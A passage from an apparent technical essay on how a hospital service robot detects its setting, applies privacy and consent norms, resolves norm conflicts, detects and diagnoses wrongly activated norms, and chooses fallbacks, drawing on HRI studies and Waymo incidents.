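During the ward round, the medical team gathers around the bed to discuss the patient's illness. In the survey by Marin and colleagues, this practice scored 4.10, close to the middle of the scale, and the answers varied more than those to any other question (standard deviation 1.79). Some patients evidently don't mind the discussion and others dislike it a good deal, so a robot that joins in may need different norms for different patients.

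In the afternoon the patient's family arrives, and twenty minutes later the patient's heart stops. The emergency suspends the norms about noise and knocking, but some others should still apply. For example, staff may still want a screen around the bed. *Opening Pandora's box in the emergency room* describes how easily privacy norms give way under pressure. Nurses sometimes discussed decisions and prognoses within earshot of other patients, and one patient recalled overhearing strangers' social security numbers from behind a screen.

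In a shared room, each bed can also have its own settings, so one patient's family visit takes place in another patient's bedroom. In *Home-based telemonitoring versus hospital admission in high risk pregnancies*, women disliked having roommates overhear their talks with doctors and family, although half of the hospitalized group found contact with a roommate supportive. A robot that stores one list of settings for the whole room cannot represent that one patient is sleeping by the window while another has a birthday party by the door.

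A hospital room with only one patient is still several settings at once. In *One size fits all?*, a study of a hospital with only single rooms, two thirds of the patients interviewed preferred single rooms, and privacy was a major reason. Nurses still came in on regular rounds, partly because patients in single rooms could become isolated.

### Who may hear about the patient

The last row of the first table, on speaking about the patient's condition, is the clearest case of people in the same room needing different treatment. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, explains why. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, and keeping information secret is only one way of following them. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applies the theory to public surveillance.

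*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that a complete privacy norm specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may flow. If the robot gives a patient's blood test result to her nurse, the recipient is a member of the treating staff and the condition is confidentiality. If it gives the same result to her daughter instead, the condition changes with the recipient, and the patient must agree.

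When the nurse and the daughter are both at the bedside, a robot that speaks the result aloud sends it to both. That flow is appropriate for the nurse but may not be for the daughter. The robot can avoid the breach by sending the result to the nurse's phone instead. A robot can also reveal a diagnosis without speaking. Paala and colleagues note that anyone who sees a patient's medication may be able to infer the illness, so a delivery robot with a transparent drawer would create this risk at every bed.

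In Nissenbaum's theory, roles, activities and purposes make up a context, and she warns against thinking of contexts as places, even though people associate a hospital with healthcare. The patient's room fits this theory well, because the daughter brings family life into it and the nurse brings healthcare. A robot therefore cannot tell from its map alone, however accurate, who may hear a test result.

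*Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (Coggins, 2024) argues that the theory covers only part of privacy. A robot can intrude on people without learning or revealing anything, just by engaging them when they want to be left alone. Coggins cites a report about MIT students who shared a workspace with Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. When they worked late, they hung a curtain between themselves and the robot because its gaze distracted them. A hospital robot that greets a family sitting with a dying relative would intrude in the same way, even if it recorded nothing. It therefore needs norms about when to approach people as well as about information.

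### Features, trees and roles

Letting single features activate norms suits a blended room because the features don't compete. A sleeping person, a nurse's uniform and a visitor can each activate a norm at the same time. The scores for procedures with and without a screen suggest that a robot can also infer a good deal from a single feature about what a patient will find acceptable.

The method works badly when people cannot control the feature themselves. In *Do Simulated Hospital Admissions Reflect Reality?*, volunteers spent 24 hours as patients. They could not leave bed without a nurse's permission and had to ask a nurse to open or close the door or curtain. An open curtain there does not show that the patient is happy for a robot to enter, because she may have been unable to close it herself.

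Some norms apply only when certain features occur together. A robot has reason to report aloud to a nurse at the bedside, but a roommate within earshot is a reason to say nothing. When both are present, the better norm is often to report quietly or somewhere else.

Krishnamoorthy's context trees are decision trees that can store combinations of place, people and task. Several norms can be active at once, because each kind has its own priority. His example tree for a hallway first checks whether there is a fire, then whether the robot's owner is there, and then whether the owner is walking toward the fire. The norm of protecting the owner activates only if all three are true.

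The weakness is that Krishnamoorthy gives each feature of a scene exactly one value, so "who is present" might be "nurse" or "visitor". For a room with both, a designer would have to add a new value, "nurse and visitor". Four kinds of people can be present in 15 combinations, and the tree needs examples of each combination. Asking separately about each kind of person avoids the extra values, but the tree still has to learn what to do in each combination.

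When the tree meets a value it has no branch for, it substitutes the most similar one it knows. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of a robot that has seen its owner cook in the kitchen but never a guest. It treats the guest as the owner and activates the same norms. To measure similarity, it uses SimRank, which rates two things as similar if they appear alongside similar things:

s(a, b) = C / (|I(a)| × |I(b)|) × the sum of s(x, y) over all pairs

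Here I(a) and I(b) are the sets of things that a and b appear with, and x comes from the first set and y from the second. C is a constant between 0 and 1. Everything has a similarity of 1 to itself.

Suppose visitors and nurses both appear with "patient's room", "daytime" and "talking to the patient", while cleaners appear with "patient's room" and two things that visitors don't appear with. If C is 0.8 and the similarity between any two different things starts at zero, the first pass gives visitors and nurses a similarity of 0.8 × 3/9, or 0.27, and visitors and cleaners 0.09. A robot with no branch for visitors would then treat the patient's daughter as a nurse and tell her the test results.

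That error suggests tying norms to roles. The robot would give way to anyone acting as a nurse and withhold test results from anyone acting as a visitor, wherever they met. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) puts parts of Nissenbaum's theory into formal logic, with norms that depend on whom the information is about and on past and future actions. According to Kafura's lecture slides, *Contextual Integrity* (2009), each role in this model belongs to exactly one context. A blended room therefore needs no label of its own, because the roles of the people in it identify the contexts.

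Roles are hard to detect, though. A nurse who visits her sick father after her shift may still be wearing her uniform, but she is there as his daughter and has no professional reason to hear his results. A robot that relied on a badge reader would identify her correctly but get her role wrong. It would also have to know whether she is on duty and whether her father is her patient.

### Asking for consent

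The robot can also ask for permission. Consent changes what the robot may do in a setting, though not which setting it is in. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) uses legal distinctions to show what a robot would need to understand about consent. In both express and inferred consent, the person is actually willing. A person gives express consent by stating it, as when a patient says, "You can tell my daughter," and shows inferred consent through conduct, as when a patient holds out an arm for the blood pressure cuff.

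Consent is merely apparent when a person is unwilling but the other party reasonably believes they are willing. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a nurse touches a patient to take her blood pressure, with no way of knowing that the patient, who has never been to a doctor, dislikes being touched. The law may excuse the nurse, but the act is still wrong in a way it would not be with actual consent. A robot acting on apparent consent should therefore stop at the first sign of reluctance.

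Signs that a patient wants privacy are easy to miss. *Exploring person‐centred fundamental nursing care in hospital wards* describes nurses who often walked in on patients who were washing, dressing or using the toilet. The patients did not seem bothered. But in *A qualitative study of Western Australian women's perceptions*, a new mother recalled that staff came in while she was breastfeeding and told her not to mind them, though she did mind. A robot trained on such scenes could learn that nobody objects to being walked in on.

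Consent also has limits that the robot must store with it. Permission to tell the daughter about today's blood test does not extend to the son, or to next week's biopsy. Sarathy and colleagues describe a headwaiter who asks "May I?" and takes a guest's coat. The guest consents to this by holding out their arms, but has not consented to a pat-down. In a norm record, consent creates a permission with its own activation and deactivation conditions, so a robot that stores only "patient said yes" risks a stale activation.

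The patient cannot waive every norm. She cannot let the robot skip disinfection, because that norm protects the next patient, and she cannot consent on behalf of her roommate. Sometimes another person must consent. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule under which patients may see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves.

Asking can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Asking a sleeping patient for permission to enter wakes her. Asking "May I tell your daughter about your test result?" in front of the daughter reveals that there is a result and makes it awkward to refuse. The robot could ask on admission instead, but the patient would then have to decide about situations she can't foresee. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, makes a similar objection to websites that rely on notice and consent, because people cannot understand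 all the relevant facts when they choose. She argues for substantive norms that limit what information may flow. On a ward, that would mean sensible defaults for most cases and questions only where patients are known to differ, such as whether to discuss their illness at the bedside.

### When the active norms conflict

Activating every relevant norm prevents missed norms but creates more possible conflicts. Suppose each of the room's three settings has five norms. With one label, the robot has five active norms and ten pairs that might conflict, while with all three settings active it has 15 norms and 105 pairs.

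Planning also becomes harder. Krishnamoorthy's ready-made plans save time when most norms apply in different places. But he notes that if every norm interacts with every other, the method has to solve the full problem it was meant to avoid. A blended room brings planning closer to that case because it combines norms that would otherwise apply in different places.

Some norms conflict only because of how they are worded. Suppose a doctor changes a patient's dose during a family visit. The norm "announce dose changes aloud" conflicts with the norm "do not reveal the patient's treatment to visitors". If the second ranks higher and the robot drops the first, the nurse may give the old dose. If the first norm were instead "make sure the nurse knows of dose changes", the robot could satisfy both by sending the nurse a message. Tomic and colleagues found a similar solution when their robot displayed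 its request beside a sleeping child. Designers should therefore write norms in terms of their purpose, and have the robot look for an action that satisfies all of them before it ranks them.

If the norms become active in turn, the robot can get stuck in a loop. Outside the room, only the norm of delivering on time is active, so the robot goes in. Inside, the norm of not disturbing a sleeper becomes active, and the best action is to leave. Back in the corridor, that norm turns off, and the robot goes in again. When Krishnamoorthy's system detects that it is repeating the same action in the same state, it switches to a plan computed with both norms active.

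Other conflicts are real. If a patient's medication is due at two in the morning and she must be awake to take it, the robot has to wake her or give it late. Krishnamoorthy lets priorities vary with the situation, so punctuality could outrank sleep for an antibiotic but not for a vitamin. Somebody still has to set those priorities, and the right ones may depend on how badly she has slept this week.

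A fixed ranking can also defeat the purpose of a norm. Visiting hours may end at eight so that patients can rest, but few nurses would send a family away from a dying patient at five past. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm and that research on machine ethics has neglected this spirit. A designer could add an exception for dying patients, but can't list every other exception.

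### Agreeing on what the setting is

All of these remedies assume that there is a fact about which settings apply and that the robot's task is to find it. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) question that assumption, arguing that people and machines may need to negotiate what counts as a normative context. They build on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, which holds that thinking can depend on things outside the head, such as a notebook. They likewise treat a norm as depending partly on external cues and on how people apply it together, so a robot cannot hold all of it in its own software.

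Suppose a nurse arrives to change a dressing while the patient's daughter is visiting. The nurse considers the visit over, but the daughter thinks she has another ten minutes. Both can see the same room, clock and people, so a better setting detector would not resolve the disagreement. The norms that apply to the robot depend on what the two of them agree to do next. The robot may influence that decision, because rolling in with a tray of dressings makes the room more of a workplace.

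Researchers also disagree about what "social context" means. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* examined 58 robotics papers that made substantial use of the term and found that only four defined it. Two definitions covered roles and surroundings, while the other two covered only how people and robots were positioned or moving. A robot built on either of the last two could pass politely between the nurse and the daughter without registering that they were disagreeing.

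Software can, in principle, represent such a disagreement. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019) reports that Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Michael Tschantz added a layer of interpretation between norms and the state of the world, so that their formal model could accommodate disagreements about that state. A robot with such a layer could store both "visit over, according to the nurse" and "visit continuing, according to the daughter". The conflict would give it a reason to wait or ask, although the model alone would not determine whose view should prevail.

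People also want such different things from robots at the bedside that a designer cannot settle everything in advance. Patients interviewed for *Robots in Healthcare?* did not agree on any task that a robot should take over. One 63-year-old woman would not have minded a robot taking her vital signs because she felt fine, but she thought that someone really ill needs a nurse's smile or a hand to hold. A patient who accepts a robot taking these measurements could therefore find it unwelcome once her condition worsens.

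Nurses tend to have other concerns. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, nurses discussing a robot for bedside care named the aspects they considered most important. Safety received ten mentions, ease and efficiency of use eight, and personal privacy one. Each nurse could name only three aspects, so the low count for privacy doesn't mean that nurses disregard it. But a hospital that asked only its nurses might end up with a robot that moves safely around the bed and reads out test results in front of visitors.

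*Acceptance of a robotic system for nursing care* reports the views of 67 nurses, patients and relatives who had seen a robotic arm on video or in a demonstration. Of their ratings of its usefulness and their willingness to use it, 75% were positive, and they rejected 77% of the ethical concerns put to them. They were judging a prototype and had not yet slept near it.

Negotiation can sometimes happen without a conversation. The maternity hospital in the Australian study had a relaxation room with a lockable door and a sign showing when it was in use. Mothers were rarely disturbed there, although staff kept walking into their ordinary rooms. A patient's room could have a similar sign, or a bedside switch for "resting", "visitors" and "come in" that lets the patient choose more than one at a time. The patient could then indicate what the room is for without getting up, and the robot would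 have a cue it can read reliably.

The robot can also state its interpretation of the room, for example by displaying "Waiting until your visitors leave" at the door, so that people can correct it before it acts. In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care*, staff at a children's hospital accepted a robot more readily when its role was concrete and visible. Making its interpretation of the room concrete and visible may have the same effect.

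Arnold and Scheutz's philosophical argument applies better at some hours of the day than at others. In an emergency nobody has time to negotiate, so the robot needs norms that staff have agreed on beforehand. In an ordinary dispute, the nurse has more authority than the patient, and a robot that follows whoever speaks most firmly will usually follow the nurse. A sleeping or sedated patient cannot take part, so the hospital has to decide in advance who speaks for her and what the robot should do at her door until that person arrives.

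## Detecting that the wrong norms are active

A robot with the wrong norms active will usually detect no violation, because it checks its behavior only against the active norms. To discover the mistake, it needs other evidence, such as sensor readings that show its surroundings have changed, people nearby following different norms, or someone's reaction to what it has just done. The combined records of many robots may also reveal a pattern that no single robot could find.

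### Noticing a change in the sensor data

The smoothed detector described earlier chose between two known settings. A change-detection algorithm looks for the moment when new readings stop resembling recent ones, even if the robot can't identify the new setting. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that works as readings arrive, whereas most earlier Bayesian methods analyzed a complete record afterward.

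The algorithm tracks the *run length*, the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm can't be certain which has happened, so it keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all in four steps:

1. For each possible run length, it predicts the next reading from the readings in that run.
2. When the reading arrives, it multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that this run length had given to the reading.
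3. It splits each product in two. A share of 1 − h goes to a run that is one reading longer, and a share of h goes to a run length of zero. Here h is the assumed probability of a change at any step.
4. It divides all the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the hospital robot listens for footsteps once a second. In the corridor it heard them in 36 of the last 40 seconds. It then enters a patient's room and hears none. To predict silence, it uses (k + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of readings in a run and k is the number of silent ones. The corridor run therefore gives silence a probability of 5/42, or 12%, while a run that has only just begun gives it 1/2. If h is 0.01, and leaving aside changes at any other moment, the robot's belief that something changed at the door rises like this:

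| Silent readings in the room | Probability of a change at the door |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 95% |

One silent second makes little difference, but several in a row are strong evidence of a change. The robot takes four seconds to notice the room if it raises an alarm at 50%, and five if it waits for 90%. Waiting the extra second leads to far fewer false alarms. If 10% of the seconds in the corridor are silent, independently of each other, four silent seconds in a row will occur two or three times in an eight-hour shift, and five in a row about once every four shifts. Real silences come in clusters, so false alarms would be more frequent than this at both thresholds.

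The designer also has to choose h, which *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) calls the switching rate. With h at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the robot assigns a change a probability of only 64% after five silent readings. The same paper notes that the list of possible run lengths grows by one at every step. After eight hours of one reading per second, the list has 28,800 entries, although the designer can drop those with negligible probability. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to data with stray readings. A robot with an unreliable microphone would also need this adaptation.

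Sensor readings can change while the norms stay the same. When the corridor empties at night, the footsteps stop, but the robot should still chime. The norms can also change without affecting the readings. When a patient falls asleep, for example, the microphone may pick up no difference. An alarm should therefore make the robot check again what setting it is in before it switches any norms.

### Why most alarms are false

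Changes of setting are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one check in 100 falls on a real change, and the detector catches 95% of changes but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks, it catches 95 of the 100 changes and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 checks. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

Catching every change would raise that share only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%, so designers have more to gain from reducing false alarms.

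A second look after each alarm helps even more. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed alarms are real. The robot then catches 90% of changes instead of 95%, and takes longer to do so. Like a second cue, the second look must use different evidence, such as data from another sensor.

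### Comparing the norms with what other people do

The behavior of people nearby can provide that different evidence, since many of the robot's norms apply to them too. In the scheme of Malle and colleagues, the robot uses its guesses about the setting to check its guesses about the norms, and vice versa. It can also predict further norms from a likely setting, then test that prediction by watching whether people follow those norms or by calculating how likely those norms are to apply together with the ones already active.

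Suppose the robot is 70% sure that someone is asleep in a darkened bay with several beds, so it has the quiet norm on. Nurses there lower their voices 90% of the time when someone is asleep and 20% of the time otherwise. The robot updates its odds with

new odds = old odds × P(behavior if someone is asleep) / P(behavior if nobody is).

If a nurse speaks at normal volume, the odds fall from 7/3 to 7/3 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.29, or a probability of 23%. The robot looks again, finds everyone awake and drops the stale norm. If the nurse speaks in a low voice instead, the probability rises to 91%.

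The method goes wrong when the people the robot watches are breaking the norm. Visitors may talk loudly beside a sleeping patient. If the robot judges them by the nurses' figures, the probability it assigns to someone being asleep drops to 23%, and it may start chiming. If visitors actually lower their voices only 40% of the time beside a sleeper and 20% of the time elsewhere, one loud visitor should reduce that probability only to 64%. Three visitors talking to each other are also closer to one observation than to three. A robot that counted them separately, using the nurses' figures, would be over 99% sure that nobody was asleep.

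The robot therefore needs an estimate of how often each group complies, and Malle and colleagues doubt that it can form one just by watching people. They suggest that the designer supply a starting value, which the robot updates by observing people and asking them about their norms.

Other people's responses to the behavior are a better clue. Malle and colleagues count warnings and sanctions as evidence of how strongly a community demands a norm. If a nurse hushes the visitors, the robot should conclude that the quiet norm applies, even if everyone it has heard so far was breaking it. If nobody hushes them, the robot learns less, because there may be no nurse within earshot.

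The robot can also entrench a wrong guess when nobody is breaking a norm. Suppose it is 70% sure that someone is asleep when nobody is, and it switches on the quiet norm. It then treats the active norm as evidence that someone is asleep, giving it the same weight as a nurse's low voice. Its confidence rises to 91%, and to 98% if it repeats the step, although it has observed nothing new. To prevent this, the software has to record which observations support each guess and count each observation only once.

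The robot's guess also influences where it looks. If it guesses that it is in a corridor, it may scan for trolleys and people walking and never point its camera at the bed. A designer can reserve some of the robot's attention for cues that would prove the guess wrong.

A harder problem is that people near a moving robot adjust their actions to it even when they are not otherwise interacting with it, as *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* notes. If nurses start whispering because the robot has gone quiet, the robot will take the whispering as confirmation that it should be quiet. It could avoid this by listening before it enters, when its behavior has not yet influenced anyone.

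### Reading people's reactions

People may frown, laugh or complain when a robot does something wrong. A robot that could recognize these reactions might detect a mistake without identifying which norm it had broken. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on technical faults, and norm violations have proved harder to detect.

Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, examined 201 videos of robots that served drinks, built toys, asked for directions or learned a task. They found 427 breaches of social norms, such as asking for directions again after someone had given them, and 151 technical failures. People laughed an average of 0.33 times per technical failure and 0.10 times per norm breach, and they also smiled less at norm breaches. During norm breaches, they talked to the robot more about the task and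 repeated themselves more. A robot that watches for laughter will therefore tend to detect its technical failures, while a repeated request is a better sign of a norm breach. These breaches are only a rough stand-in for activation errors, since some arose because the robot had not understood what a person said.

People laughed about 20 times as often per error when they could see an experimenter as when they couldn't. A robot alone with a patient may therefore get fewer signals than laboratory results suggest. However, the experimenter was hidden mostly in studies with particular robots and tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

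In *Head and Shoulders*, Trung, Giuliani and colleagues (2017) programmed a robot to commit both kinds of error and tracked people's head and shoulder movements. Their software performed worst on norm violations, and it detected errors well only with people who were in its training data. In a thesis at the University of Lisbon, Loureiro trained software to tell the two kinds apart, with a mean accuracy of 79.63%. Accuracy improved when the software also received data on what the robot had been doing. But the robot in that experiment broke norms by being openly rude, which is easier to notice than a chime at the wrong moment.

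ERR@HRI is a series of public competitions that gives research teams the same recordings so that they can compare methods. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used sessions in which 23 employees talked to a robot well-being coach. The coach's mistakes included interrupting and failing to respond, so many of them broke norms of conversation. The organizers' model classified 71% of the test data correctly, but a program that never reported a mistake would have scored about 83%, because mistakes filled only 17% of the test time. Reactions are also an unreliable sign of mistakes. People looked uncomfortable for about 22 minutes of the test time when the robot had made no mistake, almost as long as the 23 minutes that its mistakes took up.

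*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and a social robot or voice assistant. Its model caught 39.54% of the robots' errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions, or about one every 70 seconds if those sessions were of average length. It caught 29.03% of the moments when users tried to correct the robot, with 97 false alarms. Such moments appeared in only 3.33% of the three-second windows. At that rate, only 40% of alarms would be correct even with the 95% detector from the earlier calculation. Two teams improved on these models.

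In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, the latest round, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) provided webcam videos of 45 people watching films, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The scores of the organizers' model imply that it wrongly flagged a failure in 39 of the 43 test videos in which the viewer had seen none. In another task, models had to judge from a viewer's face, before the outcome was visible, whether the viewer expected an action to end badly. A robot that could do this might stop in time, but the organizers' model did only slightly better than chance. All three teams that submitted valid entries beat the organizers' model on at least one task. The challenge did not specifically test reactions to breaches of norms.

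Better software may not solve the problem, because people often don't show that they have noticed a mistake. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark, all of which are close to breaches of norms. After each exchange, people pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported mistakes in 27.2% of exchanges.

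The researchers' best model could not find these moments from people's faces. Its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random mistake higher than a random non-mistake, was 0.48, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same approach reached 0.78 on clips of people looking plainly confused, so it could recognize confusion when people showed it. Seventeen people who judged 20 of the conversation clips without sound recognized 50% of the mistakes and wrongly saw a mistake in 41% of the other clips. At those rates, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of a mistake only from 27% to 31%.

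Sound might have helped the raters, and the button may have reduced people's need to frown. The result still suggests that a polite patient who dislikes being interrupted will often show no sign of it that a robot could detect.

A robot can check a suspected error by asking a person. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, tested a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. Software monitored people's facial movements over a four-second window, along with their remarks. If it detected a possible error, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person saw no problem, the software temporarily became less sensitive.

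With this system, the robot detected every error that people noticed, although they reported many themselves. Reactions triggered 38.5% of the detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in packing. On average, the robot detected assembly errors after 8.98 seconds, compared with 11.22 seconds for a version that waited for people to report them. Stiber and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but participants liked being asked even when nothing was wrong. The errors were task faults, such as failing to grasp a pipe.

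To reduce false alarms, the software ignored any reaction that came more than three seconds after the arm had stopped moving. This filter would work badly for norms because it would miss many failures to do what a norm requires. A hospital robot with the same filter could block a doorway for ten minutes and ignore every angry look because it was standing still.

Public places add other difficulties. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 customers. All but one of its 43 errors drew a reaction, but people also reacted when nothing had gone wrong:

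| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, stepping in to help is a good sign of an error, while smiling and talking are nearly useless as signs. On a ward, the equivalent of stepping in might be a nurse who pushes the robot aside or reaches for its stop button. Such signals can come late, since people took 19 seconds on average to react. Groups said something useful about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also talked much more about other things.

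Cameras can also miss reactions when people turn away. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), participants watched films of failures while wearing a neckband with infrared cameras that recorded their faces from below. The neckband worked better than an ordinary camera, particularly once the software had been trained on data from the same person. It would be difficult to ask a patient to wear one, and the researchers had to discard data from two people whose large earrings interfered with the image.

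### Patterns across a fleet

Some errors are too rare for one hospital to recognize. If 200 robots share the same software and each mistakenly stays silent in a corridor once in 50 nights, the manufacturer could see four cases a night, while each hospital sees only an occasional oddity. Waymo traced its school-bus incidents to a software release partly because it could compare events across its fleet.

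Comparing how often each norm comes on, and for how long, would be more useful to the manufacturer than counting recorded violations, which would not reveal missed norms. If the quiet norm comes on 40 times a night in most hospitals and never in one, that hospital's robots are probably missing it. If the norm usually stays on for five minutes and once stays on for nine hours, it has probably gone stale. If it comes on in a room with no registered patient, the activation may be spurious.

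Comparing software versions also helps. Suppose staff across the fleet press the stop button four times a week on average, but twelve times in the week after an update. If the presses are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of twelve or more in a week is about 0.1%. The manufacturer should then look at what the robots were doing when staff stopped them.

Comparing robots with each other cannot reveal a fault that all of them have had from the start, because no robot stands out. To find such a fault, someone has to check a random sample against the facts. If observers watch 300 visits to sleeping patients and the robot keeps quiet every time, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the robot misses the norm on fewer than 1% of such visits. Thirty error-free visits would rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

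### Working out which error it was

An alarm or complaint shows that something may be wrong, but seldom shows what the problem is. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (Serholt, Pareto and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot in a primary school that interrupted children and made irrelevant remarks. While one child was explaining that they needed to try again, the robot announced that it knew 7 + 3 = 10. To the child, this broke a social norm, but the researchers could trace such breaches to technical problems or limits. Teaching the robot that interrupting is rude would not help if it cannot tell that a child is still speaking.

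To find the cause, an engineer needs a log of the sensor data, the setting detector's output, the active norms, the cue that activated each one, and the scores of the actions the planner compared. The engineer also needs an independent account of the facts, for example from a nurse, because the log records only what the robot inferred.

The engineer can then replay the recorded data through the same software. An unchanged replay should reproduce the error. If it does, the engineer changes one cue and runs it again:

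| What the robot did | What the log shows | Change in the replay | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimed beside a sleeper | No quiet norm in the store | Label set to "asleep" | Still chimes | Unknown norm |
| Chimed beside a sleeper | Quiet norm stored but off, patient labeled "awake" | Label set to "asleep" | Stays silent | Missed activation |
| Chimed beside a sleeper | Quiet norm on, but an urgent delivery outweighed it | Delivery marked as routine | Stays silent | Deliberate override |
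| Stayed silent in the corridor | Quiet norm came on for a mannequin on a trolley | Mannequin removed | Chimes | Spurious activation |
| Stayed silent in the corridor | Quiet norm came on for a real sleeper | Exit from the room reported | Chimes | Stale activation |

As the last two rows show, the log must record when and why a norm became active, because only that history distinguishes a spurious norm from a stale one.

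An apparent override needs one more check, because the norm that took priority may have been spurious. For the siren set off by a television drama, the engineer should run the replay without the television's sound and see whether the siren still goes off. If the fire was real, the robot did what its designers intended, though people may still report the behavior as a fault. Some customers of the coffee robot thought it had made an error when it gripped a cup tightly or took two cups at once, although its designers had programmed it to do both.

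A replay is reliable only until the robot acts differently than it did in the recording. If the robot chimed in the recording but stays silent in the replay, the nurse will still jump at the chime. To find out what would have happened next, the engineer needs a simulation, which may get the nurse's behavior wrong.

Changing one cue at a time can also miss an error with two causes. Suppose the camera system labels a sleeping patient "awake" and her snoring is classified as speech. If either cue is enough to keep the quiet norm off, correcting only one will make no difference. The engineer then has to change cues in pairs, and ten cues form 45 pairs.

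A robot controlled by a large AI model may have no list of active norms to log. An engineer can still change a cue in the model's input, but each version needs repeated runs because the model may respond differently to identical input. Suppose the robot chimes in 18 of 20 replays of the original scene, but in only 4 of 20 when the input adds that the patient is asleep. The model probably had the norm and missed the cue. If the robot still chimes in 17 of 20 with the added cue, and stops only when the input states the rule about noise, the model may have lacked the norm or failed to apply it. The gains from stated rules in *NormAct* are ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, the engineer can ask the model in a separate session whether a robot may make noise beside a sleeping patient. If it correctly answers no, it had the norm but failed to apply it on the ward.

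## Recovering after a norm was missed or misapplied

A robot that has just chimed beside a sleeping patient has to act within seconds, while an engineer can take days to replay the log. The robot should first limit the harm, then activate the right norms, and only then repair relations with the people it disturbed. If it started with a spoken apology at the bedside, it would wake the roommate too. Correcting the activation condition comes last because it depends on the engineer's diagnosis.

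### Limiting the harm

A robot that suspects it has the wrong norms active often doesn't know which ones are wrong. It needs a *fallback*, a default behavior that it can use before it has worked out what setting it is in. It could stop, withdraw, slow down, or obey the strictest of the norms that might apply. Each of these helps in some places and does harm in others:

| Fallback | Where it helps the hospital robot | Where it makes things worse |
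|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A visitor's foot is in front of a wheel | The robot is in a doorway and a resuscitation team needs to get in |
| Withdrawing | It has rolled in on a medical examination | A nurse is kneeling behind it |
| Slowing down | People are crossing a busy corridor | A wheel is about to roll over an oxygen tube |
| Obeying the strictest norm | It can't tell whether a patient is asleep or resting | It stays silent while a blind patient walks toward it |

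Stopping is the obvious first choice because a stationary robot rarely runs into anyone, but stopped robots can block traffic. On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of them stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the cars were blocking each other, so freeing one could require moving another first.

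A stopped robot does less harm if people can move it quickly. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car during the response to a shooting. It took him about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. A hospital robot could have a handle that releases its wheels, so a nurse could push it aside in a second or two.

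For a car, withdrawing usually means pulling over, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while doing so. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo said it designs its cars to pull over after a collision even if no remote worker has confirmed the collision. In January 2026, however, a Waymo car that had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica first stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. By then the child had walked to the sidewalk. Stopping before withdrawing is safer because it gives someone time to find out where the injured person is.

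Withdrawing also requires a safe place to go and a way to get there. Several companies design their cars to pull off the road if they lose contact with remote staff. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that this design assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without the staff's help.

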